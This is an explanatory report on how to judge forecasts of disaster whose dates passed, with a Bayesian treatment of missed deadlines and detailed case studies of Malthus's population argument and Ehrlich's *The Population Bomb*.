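# Warnings That Missed Their Dates: Malthus, Peak Oil, Y2K, Climate and Other Cases Compared with AI Forecasts

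## What a dated warning claims and how it can miss

A dated warning is a forecast of harm that names, or clearly implies, a time by which the harm will come. Forecasters have put dates on famines, oil shortages, computer failures, nuclear wars and stock market crashes. Often the date has passed without the disaster, and people have argued over whether the forecaster was wrong or just early. They have the same argument about forecasts of artificial intelligence, some of which expected too much too soon, while others ruled out things that soon happened.

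If a warning's date passes without the predicted event, that is some evidence against the warning, but it cannot settle the dispute alone. Working out how strong the evidence is requires first separating the warning into its individual claims, then making a few assumptions.

### The four parts of a warning

In an invented example, an engineer inspects an old earth dam above a town and finds muddy water coming out at its foot. She reports that the reservoir is leaking through the foundation and carrying soil away. Unless the owner puts in new drains, she warns, the dam will give way within ten years and the flood will destroy the 2,000 houses below.

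She has made four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. The first is the mechanism, or how the harm would happen. She expects water to find a path through the soil and the path to widen until the dam slumps. The other three are the size of the harm (2,000 houses), the date (ten years) and a condition, "unless we act", which forecasters often leave unstated.

Two more terms help in checking such a warning. The driver is the measurable quantity that advances the mechanism, here the amount of muddy water leaking out each day. Anyone can measure it before the date arrives, and if the flow has doubled by year six, that is evidence for the engineer's warning. A countervailing force is something that works against the harm and that the forecaster left out or underrated. Silt settling on the reservoir floor, for instance, might plug the leak.

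A warning may give an event deadline, the date by which the forecaster expects a harm to happen, or an action deadline, the date by which people must act to avoid a later harm or limit. Suppose the drains take seven years to plan and build and the dam has ten years left. The owner's action deadline is then the end of year three. A resident who says at the start of year four that the deadline passed without a flood has misread the engineer, who didn't expect one then. Action deadlines can also be wrong, since the owner might start in year five and still finish in time. But it takes much longer to find that out, and a dam still standing in year four is hardly any evidence either way.

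### Five verdicts

"Right" and "wrong" are too crude for warnings with this many parts. Five verdicts cover the cases better.

| Verdict | When it applies | The dam |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The mechanism was right, and the harm came, or is still coming, after the stated date | The dam gives way in year fourteen |
| Overtaken | The mechanism was real, but a countervailing force outweighed it | Silt plugs the leak |
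| Mistaken | The mechanism did not work as the forecaster described, so a later date would not have saved the warning | The muddy water comes from a spring in the hillside |
| Averted | The harm did not come because people acted on the warning | The owner puts in the drains |
| Open | The date has not arrived, or the evidence does not yet decide the matter | It is year six, and nobody has traced the water |

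In year eleven the first four dams are all still standing and look alike from the town, so telling them apart requires evidence about the leak.

The verdict "late" is the easiest to abuse, because a forecaster can always say the harm is still coming. It needs independent evidence, such as a driver that is still rising or visible early stages of the harm. Without such evidence, the verdict should be "open" at best.

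The idea behind "averted" is older. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour. *What we got wrong*, the European Union Institute for Security Studies' review of failed predictions, also classes "successful warnings" separately. In one of its examples, a 1987 ban on chlorofluorocarbons halted the thinning of the ozone layer.

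Any forecaster with a failed date can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a test for the opposite case, a prophecy that makes itself true, which is to imagine that people had believed something else and ask whether the outcome would have changed. The same test can be applied to the dam by asking whether it would have failed if nobody had listened to the engineer. A similar dam nearby whose owner did nothing would be good evidence. Without such a comparison, people also tend to make the opposite mistake and take the repaired dam's survival as proof that the repair was a waste of money.

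Whether a warning was averted or overtaken depends on why people acted. If the owner had installed the same drains for an unrelated reason, the dam would be just as safe, but the engineer's warning would count as overtaken because it had played no part in saving the dam.

Some warnings have to be classed as "open". *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a European Environment Agency report, systematically sorts 88 health and environmental scares that various writers had called needless. About a third turned out to be real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but an American government assessment in 1996 found that it had harmed high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. For another third, Hansen and Tickner wrote, "the jury is still out". Only four met the definition of a false alarm, among them the American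 swine flu campaign of 1976 and the alarm over the sweetener saccharin.

Hansen and Tickner's figure of four includes only cases in which a government had regulated and later evidence of no harm was strong, because they were studying needless regulation. Their list of false alarms therefore omits the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, which was plainly mistaken but which no regulator acted on. The study shows that a warning's reputation as a false alarm is weak evidence that it was one, but it does not show that mistaken warnings are rare.

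Different parts of a single warning can also get different verdicts. Say the dam gives way in year fourteen, and the flood spreads over the meadows and reaches only forty houses. The engineer was right about the mechanism, but the dam failed later than she predicted and the flood was smaller. If the residents had moved uphill after reading her report, the deaths would count as averted even though the flood came.

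### How much a missed date counts

Suppose the ten years have passed and the dam is still standing, though nobody has repaired it. How much less confident should the town be that the dam is leaking?

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the mechanism (the leak) is real, and the engineer had said that a real leak gave the dam a 30% chance of failing by the date. Among 200 towns in this position, 100 have a real leak, and 30 of those dams fail within the ten years. Of the 170 dams still standing, 70 have a real leak, or about 41%. The missed date lowers the chance that the leak is real from 50% to 41%, which is a fairly small change.

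If the engineer had said 95% instead, only 5 of the 100 dams with real leaks would survive the decade, along with the 100 sound ones. The chance that a surviving dam has a leak would then be 5 out of 105, or about 5%, so the same uneventful decade would be strong evidence against a leak.

In symbols, let p be the probability that the mechanism is real before the date, and q the probability of the event by the date if the mechanism is real. After a miss, Bayes' rule gives

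p(after) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, this is 0.35 / 0.85, or 0.41. Each miss multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by (1 − q). Three successive misses with q = 0.3 therefore reduce even odds to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 to 1, a probability of about 26%.

| Stated chance of the event by each date | Belief in the mechanism after one miss | After three misses |
|---|---|---|
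| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| 30% | 41% | 26% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.01% |

The blogger Scott Alexander works through the 2% case in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. His example is a theory that each new type of weapon the United States sends to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike. Three shipments without a strike are only weak evidence against it. Alexander concludes that people should lose trust slowly in a forecaster who gives low chances and quickly in one who gives high chances, which follows from the arithmetic.

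The formula also explains why neither side answers the other's argument. People who say "early" are reasoning as if p were 1, so that the mechanism is certain and stays certain however many dates go by. People who say "wrong" are reasoning as if q were 1, so that the timing is certain and a single miss brings the probability of the mechanism to zero.

All these figures rest on a large assumption, that the timing estimate was sound if the mechanism was right. They also hold only if nobody repaired the dam and it would not have failed from some other cause. The physicist Pierre Duhem, quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), *Duhem's problem revisited*, argued that a failed prediction shows only that something in a group of hypotheses is wrong, not which one. So the engineer may have been right about the leak but wrong about how fast soil washes out.

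That possibility raises the probability of a real leak from the 5% in the simpler calculation to about 32%. Suppose there are 400 towns, 200 of them with sound dams. Another 100 have a fast leak, with the engineer's 95% chance of failure by the date, and 100 have a slow leak, with a 10% chance. After ten years, 295 dams are still standing: 200 sound ones, 90 with a slow leak and 5 with a fast one. Of those 295 dams, 95 have a real leak, or about 32%.

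So "the timing was off" can be a good defence, but a defender who keeps the mechanism has to revise the estimate of how fast it works as well as the date. Nearly all the real leaks that remain are slow, and a leaking dam that is still standing has only about a 14% chance of failing in the next ten years. An engineer who again says 95% for the coming decade has ignored the fact that the dam survived the last one.

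Stated timing estimates may often be too confident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the record of political experts, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that things experts are 90% sure of happen about 70% of the time. If the formula uses 70% instead of 90%, the probability that the mechanism is right after a missed date is 23% rather than 9%. This helps the forecaster only a little, since someone who was too sure of the date was probably too sure of the mechanism as well. "Off on timing" is also one of the standard excuses for failed forecasts in Tetlock's research, as CXO Advisory summarises it.

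A forecaster can make the defence more credible by preparing it in advance. *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum—Part 2*, an online essay about failed predictions in physics, recommends treating every precise prediction as if it came with a statement of which assumptions are most likely to be at fault if the headline number is wrong. If an engineer writes in year one that she is sure of the leak but unsure of its speed, she can say "early" in year eleven with more justification than if she first mentions the difference then.

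### Repeated warnings and the hazard rate

Many forecasters renew their warnings after a miss, so the chance that the event happens in the coming year matters as much as the chance that it ever happens. The chance per year of an event that has not happened yet is called the hazard rate. *ETL 1110-2-560*, a US Army Corps of Engineers technical letter on the reliability of components, explains that this rate can rise, fall or stay constant.

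The example above of three misses at 30% each assumed a constant rate. If each period is ten years, that rate is about 3.5% a year for a dam with a real leak. Each quiet decade then lowers both the probability that the leak is real and the chance of a failure in the next ten years. After three quiet decades, the probability of a leak has fallen from 50% to 26%, and the chance of a failure in the next ten years from 15% to about 8%.

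With a rising rate, the chance that an event will ever come can fall while the chance that it will come soon rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the bus is still running. If it is, it will come before midnight and is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. If no bus has come by 11:45, the chance that it will come at all has dropped to 43%, and by 11:55 to 20%. But the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10% at the start to 14% at 11:45 and 20% at 11:55. The tourist is therefore right to lose hope while watching the road more closely. Of 61 students who tried this problem or a matching one about a letter lost in a desk, none got the figures right, and only 12 saw that one chance falls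 while the other rises.

A town below a leaking dam may be in the same position. The longer the dam stands, the more likely it is that the engineer who warned it would fail was wrong. But if she was right, the leak has been washing out soil all along, and the danger grows each year.

Alexander makes this point with a story about a doctor. A patient wants to take an untested drug, and the doctor warns against 100 mg, then 250, then 500. None of these doses does any harm, so the patient laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was reasonable, because the risk rose with the dose. Alexander contrasts this with someone who announces before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so repeated misses should make the claim less credible.

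The story is persuasive partly because everyone knows that some dose of any drug is fatal. Because the mechanism is certain from the start, no number of misses can count against it. Falk and colleagues give a similar example. Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust he smashes makes him more confident that the pearl is in the next one. A less confident detective would have begun to doubt that there was a pearl. Alexander puts AI in the same category as the drug because he thinks it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous at any level of ability. Counting missed dates will not show whether he is right, because that depends on the mechanism.

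### Eight famous cases

This report compares AI forecasts with warnings on eight older subjects: Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population grows faster than the food supply; *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book about coming famines; *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study of growth in a finite world; peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon peak and then decline; Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000; climate change; nuclear proliferation and nuclear war; and financial bubbles.

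These cases are useful because the forecasters described a mechanism in enough detail to check, and in most cases enough time has passed to check it. The cases also cover different kinds of drivers, including physical quantities and the decisions of governments or investors. Some are easier to date than others, since nobody could dispute the date of Y2K but a bubble has no date until it bursts.

The eight are still famous cases rather than a random sample. Several are famous because the predicted event did not happen by its date, so the share that missed does not show how often warnings miss in general.

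## Malthus: population, food and the Industrial Revolution

Thomas Robert Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* appeared anonymously in 1798. Malthus was a young English clergyman who later taught economics at the East India College. He was answering William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected human society to improve without limit. Malthus thought population growth would prevent that.

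### The argument of the Essay

Malthus compared the growth of population with the growth of food production. In the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, the population had doubled in 25 years, and he took this as the rate at which an unchecked population grows. He granted that Britain might double its harvest in the next 25 years by ploughing up more land and farming it better. After that, he could not imagine farmers adding more than the same amount every 25 years.

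Malthus assumed that Britain had seven million people and just enough food for them. If the population doubled every 25 years while the food supply grew by enough for another seven million, there would be 28 million people and food for 21 million after 50 years, and 112 million people and food for 35 million after a century. After three centuries, the population would be 4,096 times its starting size and the food supply 13 times.

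These figures show how much population must be held back. They are not forecasts, because a population cannot outgrow its food supply for long. Malthus called whatever holds population back a check, and positive checks, such as hunger, disease and war, increase deaths. Preventive checks reduce births, for example when a labourer delays marriage because he cannot afford a family.

In 1798 Malthus argued that every check on population was a form of either misery or vice, so no reform could get rid of both. In 1803 he published a much longer edition under his own name, which allowed for a check that was neither. He called it "moral restraint", which according to Macfarlane (2002) meant marrying late or not at all. This was a large concession, because a society whose members married late enough could, in principle, stay small and fairly comfortable. Malthus wrote in the 1803 preface that he had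 tried to soften some of his harshest conclusions.

Malthus gave almost no dates. Condorcet had also seen that population might outrun food, but only in the very distant future. Malthus replied that it had done so long ago. In a passage quoted by Macfarlane, he called the pressure of population on food a law of nature that "we can have no reason to expect will change". He came closest to giving a date when he predicted that if people set up Godwin's ideal society of equals, want and violence would return within fifty years. Later writers attached calendar years to the argument, most famously Paul Ehrlich in 1968.

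Malthus claimed in 1798 that ordinary people's living standards could never rise permanently. No single year could prove him wrong, but a long rise in wages alongside a growing population would count heavily against his claim.

### The modern model

Economists have since turned the argument into a simple model. Gregory Clark's chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* builds it from three assumptions: births rise with income, deaths fall as income rises, and income falls as population grows, because more people share the same land. Income therefore settles at the level where births equal deaths. If people earn more, the population grows until income falls back to that level, and if they earn less, it shrinks until income recovers.

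A version close to the one that Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, use can be written in two lines:

income per worker: y = (R / L)^α

surviving children per adult: n = y / s

Here L is the number of workers, and R is the amount of land multiplied by how well people can farm it. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters. Population holds steady when n = 1, which happens when income equals s. Technology is part of R but does not appear in s, so better technology cannot change the income at which population holds steady.

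Suppose a valley has 100 farmers, each earning 1 unit, with s = 1 and α = 0.5. A better plough then raises R from 100 to 144.

| | Farmers | Income each |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 1.00 |
| The plough arrives | 100 | 1.20 |
| One generation later | 120 | 1.10 |
| Two generations later | 131 | 1.05 |
| Three generations later | 138 | 1.02 |
| In the end | 144 | 1.00 |

The farmers who first use the plough are 20% richer and raise more children. Those children divide the valley into smaller plots, and after a few generations it holds 144 people instead of 100, each with the same income as people had before the plough.

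The resting income, at which population holds steady, need not be a starvation income. *The Malthusian Trap*, an online introduction to the subject, points out that "Malthusian" describes a relationship between population and income rather than a standard of living. Later marriage raises the resting income, and so does a disease that kills more people at every level of income.

### Evidence from before 1800

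If the model is right, societies with better technology before 1800 should have had larger populations but not higher average incomes. Ashraf and Galor tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Technology is hard to measure that far back, so they used the number of years since a region took up farming, reasoning that an early start also gave it a long lead in other techniques. To check that early farming caused dense population and wasn't just correlated with it, they also used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate, which was determined long before anyone farmed.

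The income estimates for 1500 covered 31 countries. Among these, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per person. Land that was 1% more productive went with 0.58% more people per square kilometre and 0.04% more income per person. The pattern was the same for the years 1000 and 1. None of the income effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

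With so few countries, though, this result is weaker than it sounds. The margin of error for 1500 allows for an income effect of about 0.4%, nearly a third of the effect on density. The income figures also come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and Clark treats his estimates for such distant periods as largely guesswork. Maddison may have assumed a Malthusian world in making them, but Ashraf and Galor's results held up when they checked for this. The safest reading is that technology increased population far more than incomes.

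England has much better records. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021; final version 2025) compared England's population with its real wages, or what wages could buy, from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If workers had become more productive in the meantime, wages should have been higher in 1630 than in 1300 for the same number of people.

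Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the effect of population on wages using the Black Death of 1348, which reduced the population for reasons unrelated to wages. The jump in wages that followed implies that a 10% larger population lowered wages by about 6%. They counted wage changes that population and the other measured inputs could not explain as changes in productivity. On that measure, English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by about 5% a decade from 1810.

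This is good evidence that more people meant lower wages. Higher wages had a much weaker effect on population. Doubling income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. In the valley with the plough, half the gain disappears in one generation. In preindustrial England, the same adjustment took 116 years by one estimate and 354 by another, and the second is so imprecise that population may not have responded at all.

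Such a slow mechanism still fits the evidence across countries, because even 354 years is short compared with the fifteen centuries Ashraf and Galor covered. It also explains how places such as Song China and the Dutch Republic could prosper for generations without permanently escaping the Malthusian trap.

### Whether the trap had already loosened

Some economic historians think the mechanism had stopped working in England before Malthus described it. In *From Malthus to Solow*, Crafts and Mills (2009) found no sign of a positive check and concluded that the preventive check broke down in the middle of the seventeenth century, about 150 years before Malthus wrote.

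The same two economists later changed their minds. Their first study used daily wages. *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) used improved methods and annual earnings, which differ from daily wages because people were working more and more days a year. It found both checks before 1760, when a 10% rise in earnings raised the birth rate by about 9% and lowered the death rate by about 4%. After 1760, the effect on births was a little over half as strong and the effect on deaths was no longer detectable. The preventive check was therefore still working when Malthus wrote, although it was fading.

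The new figures raise a different difficulty for Malthus, however, because they show earnings growing by 0.45% a year after 1660, while the population rose from 5.3 million to 7.2 million by 1780. *Puncturing the Malthus Delusion* (Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, 2016) used records of wills and apprenticeships to show that the share of men working in agriculture also fell rapidly from the early seventeenth century. Fixed farmland matters less to wages when a smaller share of workers earns a living from it.

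How far the Malthusian trap had loosened by 1700 therefore depends a good deal on how many days a year people worked, which is still disputed. But almost all these studies date the first signs of escape to the seventeenth century, and none shows wages rising fast before the nineteenth.

### Growth, coal and land

Malthus had reason to worry in 1798. Daily real wages in England had slipped slightly since 1730, and the population was growing faster than ever. Crafts and Mills estimate that before 1760 the economy could absorb population growth of only 0.4% a year without wages falling. Actual growth reached 1.5% a year around 1815. In a simulation that keeps the old limit of 0.4%, real earnings fall to 12% of their 1780 level by 1840. This gives an idea of the size of the threat, though Crafts and Mills do not think such a fall could really have happened, since births and deaths would have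 reacted long before then.

In fact, earnings rose slightly over those sixty years because the limit had risen to about 1.5% a year. The two reasons were faster productivity growth and coal. Before steam power, nearly all energy came from people, animals and firewood, which needed land for food, fodder and trees. According to figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, England and Wales used about eleven times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and nearly all of the increase came from coal. They estimate that the importance of land in production (α in the model) fell by about half between 1760 and 1860.

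The model with the plough has to change to allow for this. One improvement in technology raises income only for a while, but if improvements keep coming, population never quite catches up, and the resting income is permanently higher:

log of resting income = μ / (αγ) + a constant

Here μ is the growth of productivity per decade, and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. If productivity grows by 6% a decade, the resting income is about four times its no-growth level when land is as important as it was before 1760, and 19 times its no-growth level when land is only as important as it was in 1860. The calculation assumes that birth rates kept responding to income as they had before, so growth and coal would have been enough to break the trap even if people had never started having smaller families.

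### Smaller families

In the late nineteenth century, the link between income and births in England reversed, and richer people began to have fewer children. This was part of the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones, in which deaths usually fall first. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that education had become more valuable, so parents spent more on each child instead of having more children, and that wives had gained more say in how many children to have.

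The fall in fertility contradicted one of Malthus's assumptions, that people have more children when wages rise. A defender could attribute the fall to his preventive check, since he always said that people could limit their families, but in his account they do so because they are poor or afraid of becoming poor. If people have fewer children as wages rise, nothing pulls income back down to its resting level. Productivity growth was instead a countervailing force, because it pushed against a mechanism that was still operating.

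It may not do so forever. Suppose that in a population of 100, one person belongs to a group whose couples have five children each, while all other couples have 1.5. If children copy their parents, whether for genetic or cultural reasons, the large-family group makes up about 55% of the population after four generations. The total has shrunk to 70 by then, but it is about to grow quickly. On this argument, low birth rates are temporary because the people who still have large families become a growing share of the population.

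The usual reply is that many children do not copy their parents. If half of the group's children choose ordinary-sized families instead, its share after four generations is only about 6%. The group would still take over eventually if nothing else changed, because it keeps growing while everyone else declines, but it would take much longer. Over a century or more, something else probably would change, since people's reasons for wanting children could shift several times before selection had much effect. And high birth rates would bring back the old pattern only if population also grew faster than the economy could absorb. The verdict on this part is therefore "open", and nobody can say by what date it should be settled.

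### The verdict

Malthus's mechanism largely held before about 1800, though it worked more slowly in England than his 25-year doublings would suggest. After that, his warning was overtaken by sustained growth that depended less and less on land. This growth became strong enough to counteract the mechanism at about the time he published.

The label "mistaken" fits one part of Malthus's argument, the assumption that people will always have more children when they can afford them. That assumption failed only in the late nineteenth century, when wages had already been rising for decades. "Late" does not fit, because the population kept growing and the harm did not follow. England had about six million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860, and the larger population was better paid. "Averted" does not fit either, because steam engines were already at work in 1798 and nobody had built them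 in response to the Essay.

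## The Population Bomb and the famines it forecast

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for his work on butterflies, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. He wrote it with his wife, Anne, though only his name is on the cover. It sold millions of copies and made Ehrlich a regular guest on American television. Like Malthus, he argued that population was growing faster than the food supply, but he also gave dates for the famines he expected.

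### What Ehrlich forecast

Ehrlich (1968) opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that famines would come in the 1970s and that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" despite any crash programmes. He said nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate", and that the outcome would probably be clear within nine years. Later editions changed the period in the opening lines to the 1970s and 1980s, extending the deadline by ten years, but kept the same death toll.

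This warning is unusually easy to check. It includes a deadline for the famines, a toll of at least 200 million deaths, and a death rate that anyone could look up afterwards. It also lacks the usual condition, "unless we act". Ehrlich thought that growing more food could save many lives, but that it was too late to prevent the famines.

India was Ehrlich's main example. He quoted Raymond Ewell, who could not see how the country could feed 200 million more people by 1980. He also quoted Louis Bean, who gave two-to-one odds that Indian grain harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient by 1971, "if ever".

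William Paddock, a plant pathologist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, had already proposed a policy based on the same outlook in *Famine 1975!* (1967). They argued that the United States would soon have too little spare grain to feed every hungry country and should adopt triage, the method army doctors use when there are more wounded than they can treat. The United States would send grain only to countries it could rescue, and none to those that could manage alone or were beyond saving. They put India, Egypt and Haiti among the countries beyond saving, and Pakistan and Tunisia among those that should receive food. Ehrlich praised their "courage and foresight", according to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*.

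Ehrlich also included three scenarios for the next fifteen years or so. One ends with more than 100 million Americans dead from Chinese nuclear fallout, and another with cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors of a world war. Critics should not count the wars and plagues in these scenarios as failed predictions, because he called the scenarios "just possibilities, not predictions" and said that none would come true as written. They can count the famines, because he also said the scenarios described the kinds of disasters that would occur in the "famine decades", and all three contain mass famine. In the one he offered as cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve.

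Critics also like to quote Ehrlich's 1970 remark that he would take even money on England not existing in 2000, and Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) repeats it. Even money means a 50% chance, so England's survival counts against him much less than the absence of famines that he had called certain.

### The record

An extra 200 million starvation deaths in the 1970s would have meant 20 million a year in a world of about four billion people, and raised the death rate by about 5 per 1,000. According to the encyclopedia article, the rate instead fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90. The world's population has more than doubled since the book came out, and calories per person have risen by 24%.

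Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s by the usual estimates, mostly in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, and one or two million in the 1980s. The toll for the 1990s is less certain, because estimates for North Korea alone range from a few hundred thousand to more than two million. Even by the high estimates, famine killed fewer people in those three decades than it did in China between 1959 and 1961, when at least 15 million died.

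Ehrlich's forecast came closest to the truth between 1972 and 1974, when bad harvests in several countries sharply raised grain prices and Bangladesh had a severe famine. But the economist Amartya Sen found in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974 than in the years on either side. Farm labourers had lost wages because of floods just as the price of rice rose sharply, so they could not buy the food that was available. This casts doubt on Ehrlich's mechanism as well as his dates, because he attributed famine to too little food for the number of people, and the total supply was not the main problem in Bangladesh.

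India's harvests, from government figures, look like this.

| Year | Grain harvest | Population | Grain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 (drought) | 72 million tons | about 490 million | about 150 kg |
| 1970–71 | 108 million tons | 548 million | about 200 kg |
| 1980–81 | 130 million tons | 683 million | about 190 kg |

India's harvest stayed within Bean's range for one year. It passed 99 million tons in 1969–70 and has rarely fallen below his upper limit since. Ewell was roughly right about how many people India would add by 1980, but he was wrong that the country could not feed them.

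The last column shows less progress than some of Ehrlich's critics suggest. Grain per person was slightly lower in 1980–81 than ten years earlier, and many Indians still ate badly. But the grain supply had roughly kept pace with population growth, which Ehrlich had ruled out.

### How the Green Revolution raised yields

The main reason was new wheat and rice varieties and the farming methods that went with them. William Gaud, head of the American aid agency, called this the "Green Revolution" in March 1968, two months before Ehrlich's book appeared.

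Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. If a farmer gives them a lot of fertilizer, they grow heads of grain so heavy that the stems fall over, and much of the crop rots on the ground, so extra fertilizer soon stops being worth the money. In Mexico, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed local wheat with a short Japanese type. The new plants had short, stiff stems that could hold up a heavy head, and they put more of their growth into grain instead of straw. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did much the same with rice, and released their best-known variety, IR8, in 1966.

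Many of the new plants also ripened faster and did not need a particular day length to flower. Farmers could grow them in more places and often fit a second crop into the same year. The plants did not grow well on dry, unfertilized land, so the change also depended on irrigation and fertilizer.

India bought 18,000 tons of Mexican seed wheat in 1966. Its government guaranteed farmers a minimum price, subsidized fertilizer and irrigation, offered credit and set up a public corporation to buy and store grain. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how farmers came to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land. Punjab and Haryana, which had water, gained far more than regions that relied on rain. Heavy pumping and fertilizer use have strained groundwater and soil.

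### What anyone could have known in 1968

Ehrlich called the new grains the current programme with the highest potential for reducing the coming famines, and reported an estimate by Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, that farmers had planted 16 million acres of them in 1967–68. But he also wrote that much land was unsuitable and that farmers lacked credit, and he cited William Paddock's warning that a disease might sweep through varieties that nobody had tested for long. Ehrlich concluded that it would be wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates of food production until the seeds had been proven.

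Assuming the new wheat would fail was sensible advice for a government storing grain, because nobody in 1968 could be sure the crop would stay healthy. But Ehrlich presented this planning assumption as a certain forecast in his opening lines. Anyone who gave the seeds even a one-in-three chance of working could not consistently say that nothing would prevent the famines.

Ehrlich's evidence for a worsening trend was also thin. By his own account, food production in poor countries had kept up with population until about 1958. The "first dramatic blow" came in 1965 and 1966, when harvests failed, and in 1966 the world had 2% less food per person. In 1967 production per person recovered by 5 or 6%. Ehrlich attributed the recovery largely to good weather, but he did not discount the two bad years in the same way, even though drought had ruined India's harvests in both.

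The slowdown in population growth was much harder to foresee. Ehrlich used a doubling time of 37 years, which means growth of about 1.9% a year. The world's growth rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Hayward emphasizes in *Paul Ehrlich, RIP* that *The Population Bomb* came out just as world fertility was peaking, but a peak can be recognized only afterwards. In 1968, Ehrlich reasonably compared people who cheered at each dip in the birth rate to someone who thinks spring is coming because 22 December is two degrees warmer than the day before.

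Ehrlich had less support for his claim that voluntary family planning could not control population. He knew that birth rates had fallen as countries industrialized, and that they were falling in Taiwan and South Korea, but he thought it foolish to count on the same elsewhere. Birth rates have since fallen without compulsion in most of the world.

The new grains, not falling birth rates, explain why the famines forecast for the 1970s did not happen. About 40% of people in poor countries were under 15 in 1968, so the parents of the next decade's children had already been born, and so had most of the people who would need feeding. Smaller families help explain why the famines did not come later.

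### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought people would always find new supplies and substitutes for scarce materials, so prices would tend to fall. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and the scientists John Holdren and John Harte accepted and chose five metals: copper, nickel, tungsten, chromium and tin.

On paper, they bought 200 dollars' worth of each metal, or 1,000 dollars in all. Ten years later, they would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the metals were worth more than 1,000 dollars, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. Simon took the greater risk, because Ehrlich's side could lose at most 1,000 dollars while his own possible loss had no limit.

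All five metals became cheaper in real terms. Together they lost about 58% of their value over a decade when the world's population grew by more than 800 million. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Stanford Professor known for the book ‘The Population Bomb’ dead at 93*.

Simon was also lucky. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60% of them. The real bet began when metal prices were high after the boom of the 1970s, so they had more room to fall. One decade of metal prices is therefore poor evidence that Simon was right about resources in general.

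This does not show that Ehrlich was right. Counting wins ignores their size. If a price rises by 10% in each of six decades and falls by 13% in each of four, Ehrlich wins six bets out of ten, but the price ends up about where it started. Ten-year periods that begin a year apart also share nine of their years, so a century contains far fewer independent tests than it seems to. The bet was also about metals, so Ehrlich could have won it in 1990 even though the famines had not happened.

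### "Premature" or wrong

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and the argument over his forecasts started again. The New York Times called them "premature" and attributed the criticism to "conservatives and academic rivals", a phrase that Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2026) quotes. Hayward and the Breakthrough Institute objected to the word "premature".

Calling the forecast "premature" means that the famines are late, and that claim would need signs such as food per person falling or deaths from hunger rising as population growth outpaced the harvest. This was a respectable position in 1970. Borlaug said in his Nobel lecture that year that the new grains had bought only a temporary reprieve and that population control was also essential. Since then, population growth has slowed by more than half and food per person has risen. The United Nations expects the population to peak at just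 over 10 billion around 2080, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). Anyone who still expects the famines has to explain why they would come now, as population growth slows, when they did not come while it was fastest.

Ehrlich defended his forecast partly by citing the number of people who had starved since 1968. He put it at 200 million or more in a letter to the New York Times, which Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* reproduces, and in 2009 he suggested 200 to 300 million. Spread over 41 years, that comes to between 5 and 7 million deaths a year, whereas his forecast of "hundreds of millions" implied at least 20 million a year in the 1970s alone. In 1968 he had put deaths from starvation at a minimum of 3.5 million a year, and had quoted an estimate of 5 million for Indian children alone. His later figures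 describe the chronic hunger that already existed continuing in a much larger population, which is terrible but is not the surge he predicted.

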